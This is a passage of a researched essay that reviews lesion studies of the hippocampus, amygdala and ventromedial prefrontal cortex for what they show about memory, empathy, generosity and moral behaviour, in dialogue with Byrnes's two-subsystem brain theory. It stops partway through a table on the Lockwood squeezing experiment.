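For decades, Scoville's own estimate was the only guide to how much brain tissue H.M. had lost. MRI scans in the early 1990s showed that Scoville had removed less than he thought. After H.M. died in 2008, Annese, Schenker-Ahmed and colleagues cut his brain into 2,401 slices. *Postmortem examination of patient H.M.’s brain based on histological sectioning* (2014) reports that about 2 cubic centimetres of hippocampus remained on each side, with healthy-looking neurons. The right hippocampus of a healthy 78-year-old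 woman measured about 3 cubic centimetres.

H.M. still had a good deal of his hippocampus, but he could probably make little use of it because he had lost nearly all of the entorhinal cortex, the main route between the hippocampus and the rest of the cortex. About 2% of the entorhinal cortex's normal volume remained on the left and 6.5% on the right. Annese and colleagues think this disconnection contributed more to his amnesia than the loss of the front of the hippocampus did.

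Since H.M. lost so much other brain tissue, people with more selective damage are a better guide to the hippocampus. *Attenuated Boundary Extension Produces a Paradoxical Memory Advantage in Amnesic Patients* describes seven people with severe memory problems and damage to both hippocampi. Their IQs ranged from 99 to 112.

### Children who grew up with damaged hippocampi

In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people with damage to both hippocampi, which occurred at birth in one and at ages four and nine in the others. Their hippocampi were 43% to 61% of normal volume. They could not keep track of daily events, yet they attended mainstream schools, and their language and factual knowledge were low-average to average.

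Neurologists call this condition developmental amnesia. Its usual cause is a lack of oxygen around birth. Elward and Vargha-Khadem describe the largest group, 18 patients whose hippocampi were 28% to 62% smaller than normal. The patients had a mean IQ of 95, but their mean memory score was 61, compared with 108 for matched volunteers. Their reading, writing and arithmetic were in the normal range.

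The best-studied patient is Jon, an Englishman born at 26 weeks who lost about half the volume of each hippocampus. *Imagining fictitious and future experiences* gives his IQ as 114. He attended a normal school until he was 18. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* reports that he later worked as a gardener's assistant, although his memory made working difficult. On one visit to the researchers in London, he found the lift at the Underground station out of order and climbed 171 steps. When he arrived, he told them he had taken the lift, because he always took it.

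Jon's general knowledge was slightly better than that of eight university students. When researchers taught them all new facts, the students needed about three presentations to learn them, while Jon could recall only half after six. Twelve weeks later, he recalled 33% of the facts from the second lesson and the students recalled 41%. The scores were this close because the students had forgotten more than Jon had. The comparison is also weak, because the students' scores varied so much that, by Crawford and Howell's test, Jon would have counted as impaired only if he had recalled less than about 15%.

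How much patients learn depends heavily on how they practise. Three of them, including Jon, learned only about 35% of a text when they had to recall it after each reading. In a later experiment, four patients watched videos of the same material and took a multiple-choice test after each viewing. They could then answer 85% of the questions without seeing the choices. People with developmental amnesia recognise things much better than they recall them, and recognition may be how facts reach the cortex. The cortex next to the hippocampus probably supports recognition, and it looks intact in Jon.

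### Whether the remaining tissue explains their learning

Duff and colleagues think these cases have misled the field. Researchers first asked whether semantic memory depends on the hippocampus as episodic memory does. After H.M. failed to learn a single word, researchers began to treat any learning at all as evidence that semantic memory does not. Duff and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring a patient to learn new, arbitrary facts as fast and as well as other people. They know of no replicated case that meets it.

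Elward and Vargha-Khadem acknowledge that the hippocampus normally helps people learn facts quickly. But a slow learner can still end up knowing a great deal, and Jon's general knowledge is good evidence of this, even if he needed far more exposures than his classmates.

Jon may owe some of that knowledge to the half of each hippocampus he still has. A brain scan suggests that this tissue still works, because his hippocampus was more active when researchers reminded him of the few events he truly remembered than when they reminded him of events he only knew had happened. However, Duff and colleagues cite an estimate that a 40% loss of volume means nearly all the neurons are gone, in which case the remaining tissue could do little.

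Across patients, a smaller hippocampus is associated with worse recall but not with worse recognition. The surviving tissue therefore seems to support their remaining recall, while recognition depends on something else. To rule out any hippocampal contribution to learning facts, researchers would need to find someone who grew up without a working hippocampus.

The effect of hippocampal damage also depends on age at injury. A child with severely damaged hippocampi can still acquire ordinary general knowledge, but an adult with similar damage struggles to add to what they already know. P.S., a woman whose brain was deprived of oxygen at 40, has damage largely confined to the hippocampus, as Jon does. She kept her old knowledge but did poorly when tested on words and famous people that had appeared since her injury. A young brain may develop a way of learning facts that an adult brain cannot,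 though nobody has given the same tests to people injured as children and people injured as adults.

### Understanding people without remembering events

People may work out what someone else is feeling by remembering a similar experience of their own. If this were necessary, a person without episodic memory should be bad at theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe and feel.

K.C. lost nearly all of both hippocampi in a 1981 motorcycle accident, which also damaged his amygdalae, thalamus and other regions. He could not recollect any event from his life. *Eliminating episodic memory?* notes that he also could not imagine events in his future. His intellect was intact, and in 2007 R. Shayna Rosenbaum and colleagues reported that he and another person with amnesia passed standard tests of theory of mind.

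Rabin, Carson and colleagues point out in *Imagining Other People's Experiences in a Person with Impaired Episodic Memory* (2013) that such tests are about strangers or fictional characters. Understanding a friend may depend more on shared history. In brain scans, healthy people use the hippocampus more when they imagine the thoughts of someone they know.

K.C. was outgoing before the accident. Afterwards, according to *Memory as Social Glue*, he was friendly and polite but reserved, and he rarely started a conversation. This could be a loss of social motivation, but his injuries were too widespread to attribute the change to hippocampal damage.

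Other people with hippocampal amnesia make few new close friends. *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior* suggests this is because they cannot learn new people's names or remember what they did together. That would make friendship difficult for anyone, however much they wanted it. They can cooperate well with people they already know. In one experiment, four patients described abstract shapes to a spouse or friend, who had to arrange matching cards. The pairs developed shorthand names for the shapes, such as "siesta man", as quickly as healthy pairs did.

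### Empathy and giving

*Empathy in Hippocampal Amnesia* (Beadle, Tranel and colleagues, 2013) tested more directly whether these patients care about others. Three people with damage to both hippocampi, whose IQs were 84, 94 and 98, and three healthy people filled out questionnaires. The patients rated themselves lower on taking other people's perspectives (14.7 against 22.0 out of 28) and on empathic concern (20.3 against 23.0).

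The three healthy volunteers seem to have been unusually empathetic. A separate group of 20 older adults averaged 17.7 for perspective-taking and 20.8 for concern. Compared with that group, the patients scored somewhat lower on perspective-taking but about the same on concern. One relative rated a patient's concern below the patient's own score, and another rated it well above.

Two of the patients then listened to a recording of an actor playing a man who breaks down on the anniversary of his son's death. They became at least as sad as their healthy counterparts, but the recording did not make them feel more "sympathetic" or "compassionate" than an ordinary conversation did.

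In the last experiment, participants divided $10 between themselves and a supposed opponent after reading a note from that person. One note described running errands, and the other described a diagnosis of a possibly fatal skin cancer. Seven healthy people gave an average of $4.14 after the errands note and $5.71 after the cancer note. One patient gave $4 both times, and the other gave $6 both times.

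Beadle and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that the hippocampus contributes to empathy. The patients were not stingy, however. They gave $5 on average, and one gave a healthy stranger more than most people give a sick one. Their failure to give more to the sick person was not unusual either. Healthy people's responses varied so much that, by Crawford and Howell's test, about one in five would also give the sick person no more than the healthy one.

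Studies of moral judgement also give little reason to think that these patients stop caring. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, gave people with damage to both hippocampi dilemmas in which harming one person would save others. The patients rejected the harm more often than healthy people did, and their skin responses showed stronger emotion. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, when such patients learn that someone has done wrong, they also change their opinion of that person more than healthy people do. However, the patients were only judging stories, so they did not have to give anything up for anyone else.

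H.M. showed little initiative or emotion, which Annese and colleagues attribute to the loss of the front of his hippocampus and most of his amygdala. Yet he was courteous, and he said of Scoville's research, "What he learned about me helped others too".

Memory may still strengthen the wish to help. In *A role for the medial temporal lobe subsystem in guiding prosociality* (2019), Gaesser, Hirschfeld-Kroen and colleagues found that healthy people became more willing to help someone after imagining or remembering a scene of helping. Activity in a network that includes the hippocampus predicted the size of the effect. A person who cannot picture such scenes may not get this added motivation, and may forget within hours that a friend is in trouble. But the few patients tested so far give no good evidence that wanting things to go well for others depends on the hippocampus.

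## The amygdala

H.M. lost most of both amygdalae and much of both hippocampi, so his flat emotions could be due to either loss. Urbach-Wiethe disease can destroy both amygdalae and leave the hippocampi intact, which makes it easier to tell what losing the amygdala does. Adults with this damage can have normal intelligence. The effect on social motivation is harder to establish, because the same few people can look unusually generous on one test and unusually selfish on another.

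### Connections and parts

The amygdala is about the size and shape of an almond and contains at least 13 nuclei, or clusters of neurons. It receives signals from all four lobes of the cortex, and from the thalamus and hippocampus. The basolateral part helps an animal learn what a sight or sound predicts and weigh the consequences of its actions. *Estrogens, age, and, neonatal stress* states that the medial nucleus passes information about smells to parts of the hypothalamus involved in reproduction and defence. The basolateral part and the medial nucleus both connect to the central nucleus, which helps produce fast reactions such as freezing. *The Amygdala and Politics* describes how signals from the amygdala to the hypothalamus then prepare the body for fight or flight, partly by triggering the release of noradrenaline and cortisol.

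Byrnes counts the amygdala as part of the Learning Subsystem. In his theory, it could learn that a certain dog bites, but circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem would produce the fear. A person without an amygdala should therefore still be able to feel fear, though fewer things would trigger it.

### S.M. and the snakes

The Austrian researchers Erich Urbach and Camillo Wiethe described Urbach-Wiethe disease in 1929. A child develops it after inheriting a faulty copy of the gene ECM1 from each parent. The gene encodes a protein in the skin's connective tissue, so people with the disease tend to have papery, inflamed skin and a hoarse voice. Many also have calcium deposits in the brain, mostly in the amygdala, but the pattern differs from person to person. Nautilus' *How Your Brain Decides What Matters* (2026) reports about a hundred known cases worldwide.

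The disease destroyed both of S.M.'s amygdalae in late childhood, according to Medical News Today. *(Why) Do You Like Scary Movies?* reports that she still had normal IQ and language at 44.

S.M. can recognise people by their faces but cannot tell when a face shows fear. A follow-up study, *Fear and the human amygdala*, found this problem in people with damage to both amygdalae but not in people with damage to one. Even damage to both does not always cause it. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* notes that half of the reported patients with amygdala damage recognise fear normally.

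The problem may be attention. People with amygdala damage make less eye contact, and wide eyes are an important sign of fear. In the Martinos Center's *It's all in the eyes*, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that the amygdala helps people attend to the whites of another person's eyes but is not necessary for perceiving or experiencing fear.

The neuropsychologist Justin Feinstein and his colleagues tried to frighten S.M. She had often told researchers that she hated snakes and spiders and avoided them, but in an exotic pet shop she happily held and stroked a snake for three minutes. The researchers had to stop her from touching larger, more dangerous snakes. They also took her round a haunted house and showed her horror films. *The human amygdala and the induction and experience of fear* (2011) reports that she never showed fear and never said she felt more than minimal fear.

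Byrnes suggests that genes could build both the detector and the response for fear of snakes into the Steering Subsystem. If they do, S.M. should have kept this fear when she lost her amygdalae, but she didn't seem afraid of the snakes in the pet shop. Perhaps the built-in circuit passes through the amygdala, or perhaps it only draws people's attention to snakes and they learn the fear. The pet shop is also a weak test by itself, since plenty of people with healthy brains enjoy handling a snake there.

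### One breath of carbon dioxide

A later experiment supports Byrnes's view better. In *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage* (Feinstein, 2013), S.M. and two other people with damage to both amygdalae inhaled 35% carbon dioxide, which produces a feeling of suffocation. John Wemmie, one of the researchers, expected the patients to stay calm because he had found that the amygdala in mice detects carbon dioxide and produces fear in response.

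Instead, all three had panic attacks. University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013) describes them gasping for air and trying to tear off their masks after a single deep breath. Afterwards, they called the sensation panic and said it was completely new to them.

The amygdala is not necessary for fear. Feinstein and his colleagues conclude that it matters for threats from outside the body, such as a snake or a mugger, but a threat from inside the body can cause fear by another route. The brainstem is an obvious candidate for that route. *Estrogens, age, and, neonatal stress* estimates that neurons in the basolateral amygdala are about ten times less sensitive to carbon dioxide than the brainstem's main detector.

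### Whether S.M. lacks negative social emotions

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes writes that S.M. "more-or-less lacks negative social emotions". He cites her, along with autistic people and high-functioning sociopaths, as evidence that people can have general intelligence with very different social instincts.

Some evidence supports this description. S.M. is unusually cheerful, doesn't notice when others are afraid, and judges strangers to be more trustworthy than most people do. *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage* (Scheffer, Reber and colleagues, 2026) adds that people with amygdala damage tend to approach strangers readily, stand too close to them and make inappropriate comments to people they have just met. Someone who felt the usual wariness and embarrassment would probably not do this.

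S.M. lacks most fear of external threats, including threats from people, but she doesn't seem to lack negative social emotions in general. The researchers who have met her report a normal range of emotion in company, and she once walked several miles through a severe thunderstorm to comfort a friend, which suggests sympathy. An experiment on monkeys is also evidence against a general link between the amygdala and negative social emotion. Infants that had lost their amygdalae at two weeks old grimaced and screamed more than other infants when they met other monkeys.

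This correction doesn't affect Byrnes's broader point that S.M. is intelligent despite unusual social emotions. But he places the amygdala in the Learning Subsystem, so on his theory S.M. should still have all her innate drives. Her case therefore can't show that a person can lose an innate drive and remain intelligent.

S.M. is also generous. She told researchers that one winter, when she was poor herself, she gave her only winter coat and her scarf to a homeless man she met under a motorway ramp. Fearlessness could explain why she approached a stranger there and why she went out in the storm, but not why she gave up the coat. These stories are anecdotes, and the one about the coat is her own account. If they are true, they are good evidence that an adult without a working amygdala can want things to go well for other people.

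### The twins

B.G. and A.M. are German identical twins with Urbach-Wiethe disease. Calcium deposits have destroyed the whole basolateral amygdala and most of the other amygdala nuclei on both sides of each twin's brain, but the hippocampus has no deposits. Abivardi, Korn and colleagues (2023), in *Acceleration of inferred neural responses to oddball targets*, report that small parts of B.G.'s central nucleus and a few neighbouring areas survive.

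In *Amygdala Lesions Reduce Anxiety-like Behavior*, Korn, Vunder and colleagues (2017) summarise the results of a long series of tests the twins took at 34. Both had average intelligence, intact verbal memory and average scores for planning and flexible thinking. They were weaker at concentrating for short periods and at listing words that begin with a given letter.

At 40, the twins played a computer game in which they collected tokens worth money while a predator waited in a corner. If it caught them, they lost all their tokens from that round. Healthy players therefore stayed closer to a safe corner as their winnings grew. The twins did this less, as did healthy people who had taken the anti-anxiety drug lorazepam.

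B.G. has severe trouble recognising fearful faces, though she can tell a fearful voice from a neutral one. She also has a smaller social network than most people, which could mean she wants less company or finds friendships harder to make and keep. *Social motives in a patient with bilateral selective amygdala lesions* (Doppelhofer, Hurlemann and colleagues) examined how one such patient shares money. People who like to share may want the largest total for everyone or the most equal split. The patient's overall prosocial tendency was unchanged, but her motives for sharing had shifted.

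B.G.'s sister A.M. had no signs of depression at 34. But when Abivardi and colleagues tested B.G. in 2017, A.M. was too ill to take part because she had major depression that had not responded to treatment. Losing almost the whole amygdala did not protect her from negative emotion.

### Choosing whether to empathise

Studies of fearful faces measure an ability, whereas Scheffer and colleagues tested whether people with amygdala damage choose to empathise when they could avoid it. They recruited 21 people with amygdala damage, 22 with damage elsewhere in the brain (but not in the vmPFC) and 24 healthy people of similar ages.

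Each person did two versions of the Empathy Selection Task, with 40 trials each. In the affective version, a participant picks one of two decks of cards on a screen, and a photograph of a child then appears. If they picked the deck marked "feel", they must focus on the child's feelings and write about them. If they picked "describe", they write about the child's appearance. They can't submit their answer for ten seconds, so neither deck lets them finish early.

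In the cognitive version, the participant first learns another person's name and birthday, such as Harley, born on October 3. They then choose whether to judge how Harley would feel about a picture or how they feel about it themselves. The picture appears, and they report whether the feeling is positive or negative.

Afterwards, participants rated how irritated, stressed or discouraged each deck had made them. The table gives these ratings for the affective version only.

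| Group | Chose empathy, affective version | Chose empathy, cognitive version | Unpleasantness of "feel" | Unpleasantness of "describe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amygdala damage | 43% | 37% | 2.05 | 2.15 |
| Other brain damage | 39% | 32% | 3.40 | 2.70 |
| Healthy | 52% | 40% | 3.08 | 2.21 |

Because of stories like S.M.'s, Scheffer and colleagues had predicted that people with amygdala damage would choose empathy more often than the others. But the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance, and the researchers conclude that the motivation to empathise is preserved.

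The study's main limitation is that all 21 patients had damage on only one side, 13 on the left and 8 on the right. The healthy amygdala on the other side is usually enough for recognising fear in faces and may well be enough for caring about people, so the study gives almost no information about people like S.M.

The data are also consistent with a moderate effect. Scheffer and colleagues report a 100% probability that the groups do not differ meaningfully, which is far too high for groups of about 20 people who varied so much. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the means and standard deviations for the affective version runs from 22 percentage points below the healthy group to 4 points above it. Any real drop may have little to do with the amygdala, though, because people with damage elsewhere chose empathy even less.

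It is also unclear what the task measures. If it measured a general willingness to empathise, people who often chose empathy in one version should have often chosen it in the other, but their choices in the two versions were unrelated. Nobody had to give anything up for the children in the photographs, so a person could choose "feel" out of curiosity. Scheffer, Reber and other colleagues have since used the same task to study people with vmPFC damage.

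The clearest difference was in the ratings. Both comparison groups found it more unpleasant to share a child's feelings than to describe the child, perhaps because many of the children looked sad or afraid. People with amygdala damage found the two about equally unpleasant. In the commentary *The emotional cost of caring*, Zhao (2026) treats this as the study's main finding and says that amygdala lesions make affective empathy less aversive.

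This could help explain S.M.'s generosity, since a person who doesn't mind sharing someone's misery has less reason to walk away from it. But if unpleasantness was what put other people off empathy, the patients should have chosen it more often than they did, and they didn't. Scheffer and colleagues also consider that the patients may have been emotionally apathetic, so that a child's feelings affected them no more than a child's clothes. The patients used about as many emotion words as the other groups, but this is only weak evidence against apathy, since people can write "sad" without feeling anything.

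### Five women in South Africa

The largest known cluster of people with Urbach-Wiethe disease lives in and around Namaqualand, a region of South Africa. The mutation goes back to a brother and sister who emigrated from Cologne in the 1600s. The neuroscientist Jack van Honk has studied a few women from this group for almost two decades. NEJM Clinician reports that five of them had damage on both sides of the brain, but only in the basolateral part of the amygdala, and the rest of the amygdala still worked.

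The women seemed calm in conversation but were unusually fearful and anxious on tests, although van Honk's team had expected them to be fearless like S.M. Research on rodents suggests that the basolateral part normally regulates the central and medial parts, so losing only the basolateral part may remove a restraint on fast defensive reactions. Amygdala damage can therefore increase or reduce fear, depending on which nuclei are left.

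In the trust game, a player receives money and decides how much to send to a stranger. The experimenter multiplies that amount, and the stranger decides how much to send back. *Generous economic investments after basolateral amygdala damage* (Van Honk, Eisenegger and colleagues) found that women with this damage sent more than other people did. In *The human basolateral amygdala is indispensable for social experiential learning* (Rosenberger, Eisenegger and colleagues), patients with this damage played repeatedly with the same partners. Healthy people learn to send less to a partner who keeps the money, but the patients did not adjust.

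Sending money in this game is an investment, so even a completely selfish player will send a lot if they expect strangers to repay generously. The women may have been too trusting and slow to learn that their trust was misplaced, rather than showing the "pathological altruism" that some researchers have seen in these results.

In *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage*, Van Honk, Terburg and colleagues (2022) found that patients with this damage also refused to harm one person to save others, even when thousands of lives were at stake. Healthy women often accepted the sacrifice. Some of the patients explained that causing harm "hurts too much". A callous person would not normally say this, though the dilemmas were imaginary.

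### Social discounting

Most people will give up more for a close friend than for a stranger. Psychologists call this social discounting, and they often describe it with the formula

v = V/(1 + kN)

Here V is the amount another person would receive, and v is how much that amount is worth to the person choosing. N is the social distance between them, from 1 for the closest person to 100 for a stranger. The discount rate k measures how quickly v falls as N increases.

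*Direct and Indirect Influence of Altruistic Behavior in a Social Network* gives the example of choosing between $40 for oneself and $55 for person 25. Someone who finds these equally attractive has a k of 0.015, because 55/(1 + 0.015 × 25) = 40. Someone with a k of 0.05 would keep the $40, because the $55 would be worth only about $24 to them. The table shows what $100 for another person is worth at each value of k.

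| Recipient | k = 0.015 | k = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Closest person (N = 1) | $98.50 | $95.20 |
| Person 25 | $72.70 | $44.40 |
| Person 50 | $57.10 | $28.60 |
| Stranger (N = 100) | $40.00 | $16.70 |

The two people treat their closest friend almost identically, but the first values a stranger's money more than twice as much as the second does. *Social discounting of pain* (Story, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats k as a measure of selfishness.

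Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues (2025), in *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage*, asked five women with basolateral damage and 16 healthy women to name eight people at different social distances. In each round, a participant received money and decided how much to share with each person. The women with damage gave less, and their giving fell more sharply as social distance increased. Differences in empathy, personality or social network size did not explain this.

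In Scientific American's *How a Tiny Brain Region Guides Generosity*, Tobias Kalenscher adds that one of the five was ungenerous to everybody, even her closest friend, while the other four were still willing to help those closest to them. A high k describes this woman poorly. To value $100 for her closest friend at only $50, she would need a k of 1, and $100 for a stranger would then be worth 99 cents to her. She seems instead to put a low value on money for other people at every social distance.

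The five women therefore seem too generous in the trust game and not generous enough when dividing money. Kalenscher proposes that the basolateral amygdala helps people balance their own interests against those of others in a particular situation, and that people without it rely on simple rules. Under these rules, they assume people are trustworthy in the trust game, refuse to harm anyone in moral dilemmas, and keep money for themselves unless the other person is very close to them.

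This explanation uses a different rule for each task, chosen after the results were known, so it could fit almost any outcome. A simpler possibility is that the women trust strangers too much but care about them somewhat less than other people do. They would then send a stranger money when they expect a return and keep it when they don't.

That simpler explanation fits a newer experiment less well. Since November 2025, Kalenscher and van Honk have had the women squeeze a handheld device, and the harder they squeeze, the more money someone else earns. The women no longer had to give up their own money. Healthy people squeeze much harder for those they love than for strangers, but according to Nautilus, the women squeezed equally hard for both.

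Equal effort alone doesn't show how much they care about other people, so how hard they squeezed matters as much as the lack of a difference. If they squeezed as hard for strangers as healthy people do for loved ones, they want to help strangers very much, but if they squeezed weakly for everyone, they may not care much about anyone.

One of the women, whom Nautilus calls Maria, is 47, has a job and is raising two teenage sons. When Kalenscher visited her in January, she was also looking after two orphaned children, apparently unrelated to her. He suspects that her brain damage makes her extremely altruistic in daily life, and easy to exploit. One visit can't establish that, but it would be odd to call her callous because of how she divides money in an experiment.

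### What is left of the callousness theory

Many researchers have linked a poorly working amygdala to psychopathy, a personality pattern that includes callousness and a lack of remorse. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* argues for this link by comparing people with psychopathy to people with amygdala damage. Both groups tend to startle less at threats, learn poorly from unpleasant events and have trouble recognising fear in faces. Brain scans also link callous traits to smaller, less active amygdalae, while people who donate a kidney to a stranger tend to have larger ones.

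Some experimental support comes from rats. Healthy rats often prefer a treat for both themselves and another rat over a treat for themselves alone. Kalenscher's team found that rats with damage to the basolateral amygdala lost this preference.

However, the similarities between the two groups mostly concern fear. S.M. has the same trouble with fear but seems to care a great deal about others, so that trouble is not enough to make a person callous. The brain scans show only a correlation. A small amygdala could be one effect of whatever made a person callous. A malfunctioning amygdala might also do harm that a missing one does not, by sending misleading signals to the rest of the brain.

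Wanting to help is also different from judging whom to help and how much. A person who repeatedly gives money to a partner who never returns it may have goodwill but poor judgement. The evidence that basolateral damage impairs this judgement is fairly good, because the women did not adjust their behaviour to their partners in the trust game or to social distance in the squeezing task. The evidence that it reduces the wish to help comes mainly from five women dividing money, one of whom differed from the rest.

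It is still plausible that amygdala damage in early childhood prevents people from learning to care about others, which is a narrower version of the theory. S.M. had working amygdalae for much of her childhood, and the South African women are losing theirs gradually. Scheffer and colleagues' patients were about 37 on average when they were injured. All of these people could have learned to care about others with the amygdala's help and continued to care without it.

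## The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, insula and cingulate

Adults who lose the amygdala may keep a concern for others that they learned with its help. This kind of explanation is easier to test for the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), because researchers have studied people who lost part of it either as adults or as babies. The adults usually keep their intelligence and still know right from wrong, but often don't act on it. People injured as babies can also have normal intelligence, but some of them seem never to have properly learned right from wrong.

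### Combining values into a choice

Someone deciding whether to help a neighbour move house weighs the neighbour's gratitude against the effort and a sore back. Many neuroscientists think the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) combines such values into a choice. It connects strongly to the amygdala and striatum, and in brain scans its activity tracks both the benefits and the drawbacks of an option. Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024) point out in *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* that the name refers more to this role than to a precise piece of anatomy. The region contains several areas that differ in cell structure and may do different things.

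People with vmPFC damage have trouble making choices when the value of the options changes or has to be learned. According to *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, they have difficulty taking fullness into account when deciding what to eat. They also tend to do badly on the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player draws cards from four decks. Two decks pay more per card but lose money in the long run. Most healthy people gradually learn to avoid them, but people with vmPFC damage often keep choosing them.

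In 1985 the neurologists Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio reported that EVR, the comptroller who had lost much of his vmPFC on both sides, still had superior scores on intelligence tests. Before the operation, he had been a happily married father of two and a leader in his community. Afterwards, he could not keep his job or his marriage.

EVR hurt himself more than anyone else, which Greene and Haidt (2002) consider typical of adults with this damage. We can't tell from his history whether he stopped caring about his family or still cared but couldn't make sensible decisions, because his terrible decisions would have hurt the people who depended on him either way.

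The most famous patient, the American railway foreman Phineas Gage, reportedly became unreliable and indifferent to other people after an explosion drove an iron rod through his skull in 1848. The evidence is limited because nobody gave him psychological tests and most of what we know about his character comes from short accounts by one doctor.

### Judging harm to others

When people with vmPFC damage consider imaginary dilemmas, they are more likely than others to approve of harming one person to benefit a larger number. McCormick and colleagues note that they found the opposite in people with hippocampal damage, who rejected such harm more often than healthy people did.

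*Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* describes evidence that people with vmPFC damage approve of the harm because they don't mind hurting the victim, rather than because they care about everyone it would save. Healthy people sweat slightly when they consider such a dilemma, and those who sweat most are the least likely to approve of the harm. People with vmPFC damage approve of it without sweating first. Their bodies also react less to pictures of other people in pain, and some studies have found that they feel less guilt.

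People with vmPFC damage still react emotionally in some situations, however. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Lockwood and colleagues cite evidence that people with vmPFC damage reject more unfair offers than other people, so they give up money to punish someone who has treated them badly. They are also prone to angry outbursts when frustrated.

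These patients may therefore still have drives such as anger but have lost some of the links that make another person's suffering matter to them. Byrnes's theory allows for such an injury. The dilemmas are weak evidence for it, though, because nobody actually gets hurt and the patient gives up nothing.

### Damage in infancy

*Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* credits Ackerly and Benton with the first report of a patient with very early prefrontal damage, in 1948. They called the result a "primary social defect". In 1999, Anderson, Bechara and colleagues described two more patients in *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage*. Both had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old, and the researchers studied them at ages 20 and 23.

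Surgeons removed a tumour from the 23-year-old's right frontal lobe when he was three months old. He recovered very well and reached the usual milestones on time. In his first years at school, he had mild trouble controlling his behaviour and getting along with other children. By age nine, he lacked motivation and had little social contact.

Both patients did reasonably well on IQ tests. Greene and Haidt report that they lied, stole, neglected their children and were sometimes violent, without apparent remorse. Attempts to improve their behaviour failed, and they did not show the usual bodily reaction to the prospect of punishment.

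Unlike adults with similar damage, they also reasoned poorly about moral questions. The University of Washington's *The Prefrontal Cortex and Moral Behavior* says the researchers placed them at the moral reasoning level of ten-year-olds. EVR had spent decades learning the rules before his operation, and he could still state them afterwards.

The vmPFC may therefore be more important for learning values than for storing them. A child who hits a playmate sees tears, gets a scolding and feels bad. If the vmPFC links the situation to the feeling, the child can learn that hitting is wrong, and over the years other parts of the brain may come to store that knowledge. An adult who loses the vmPFC still has the knowledge but no longer gets the feeling when making a choice. A child without a working vmPFC learns much less from the same scoldings.

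This would explain why damage to this region is worse when it happens early, although young brains usually recover better. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* cites two studies in which earlier damage led to milder cognitive problems but more severe problems with social and moral reasoning. Another possibility is that distant parts of the brain need signals from the vmPFC to develop normally, much as Samuel Wang proposed for the cerebellum.

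Later evidence suggests that early damage doesn't always have the effects seen in these two patients. Of seven people with prefrontal damage from their first years of life, five had the expected social problems without a general loss of intelligence, one had both social problems and broader cognitive deficits, and one had no significant problems of either kind. People whose early damage lay outside the frontal lobes did not show the same pattern, so it isn't simply the result of growing up with a brain injury. But the person with no significant problems shows that a child can sometimes lose prefrontal tissue and still learn to get along with people.

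### A boy with a malformed vmPFC

*Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* (Boes, Grafft and colleagues, 2011) describes a 14-year-old American boy, B.W., whose left vmPFC had formed abnormally before birth. He had a verbal IQ of 94 and a nonverbal IQ of 116. From the age of six, he stole, lied and became aggressive. At 11, he spent a week in hospital because he was talking about suicide, but the staff came to suspect he had invented his symptoms to get things he wanted, such as a mobile phone. Not long afterwards, he planned an attack on his father and hit him on the head with a wrench.

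B.W.'s parents were caring, and none of his siblings behaved like this. On a questionnaire about callous and unemotional traits, he scored 9, while the three siblings assessed each scored 1. He approached moral dilemmas mainly by asking how to avoid trouble for himself. For example, he said breaking a swing would be wrong because he might get detention. However, he said he shouldn't punch someone because it would cause pain, so he had learned at least one moral rule about other people.

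The case is limited evidence about a missing vmPFC because B.W.'s vmPFC was malformed, not absent, and he also had epilepsy, which worsened as his behaviour did. When surgeons later removed tissue from his left frontal and temporal lobes, they also found abnormal neurons in the left amygdala. Boes and colleagues think the amygdala is unlikely to be the main cause of his social problems, because many people with epilepsy have abnormal tissue there without such severe problems.

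They also compare B.W. with two adults who had similar damage to the left vmPFC and few or no problems in everyday life. The comparison fits the idea that early damage is worse, but the adults presumably had a healthy left amygdala and B.W. did not. As with the amygdala, malformed tissue may also do more harm than missing tissue. B.W. took all the behavioural tests before the operation, so they can't show whether removing the malformed tissue helped.

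Researchers often compare such patients to people with psychopathy, but similar behaviour can have different causes. Daniel Tranel, a neuroscientist who studied the 1999 patients, says in the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* that the typical psychopath's brain looks entirely normal on a scan.

### Squeezing a handle for a stranger

We can't tell from stories about lying and stealing whether a person lacks concern for others or has poor self-control. Lockwood and colleagues measured concern more directly by asking people to make an effort for someone else. From a database of 453 neurological patients, they recruited 25 with vmPFC damage and 15 with damage elsewhere, and compared them with 40 healthy people. Most of the patients had survived bleeding around the brain. Their lesions were small, averaging about 3 cubic centimetres.

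Each participant first squeezed a handle as hard as possible, so that the researchers could adjust the task to their strength. They then met a stranger, but saw only a gloved hand waving from behind a door. The stranger was working with the researchers, but no participant reported any suspicion.

In each round, the participant could rest and earn one credit, or work for between two and ten credits. Working meant squeezing the handle at 30% to 70% of maximum force for at least one second. In 75 rounds the credits were for the participant, and in another 75 they were for the stranger. The credits were worth up to £5 for the participant and, as far as the participant knew, up to £5 for the stranger.

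In games where people divide money, a person may give little because they don't care about the other player or because they value their own money unusually highly. This design avoids that ambiguity by having participants make an effort instead of giving up money, and by measuring how much effort they make for the same reward when they play for themselves. The task also didn't require them to read anyone's face or tone of voice, so poor social ability is unlikely to explain a failure to help.

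The table shows how many credits the people with vmPFC damage earned as a proportion of what each comparison group earned.

| Comparison group | Credits earned for themselves | Credits earned for the stranger |
|---|---|---|
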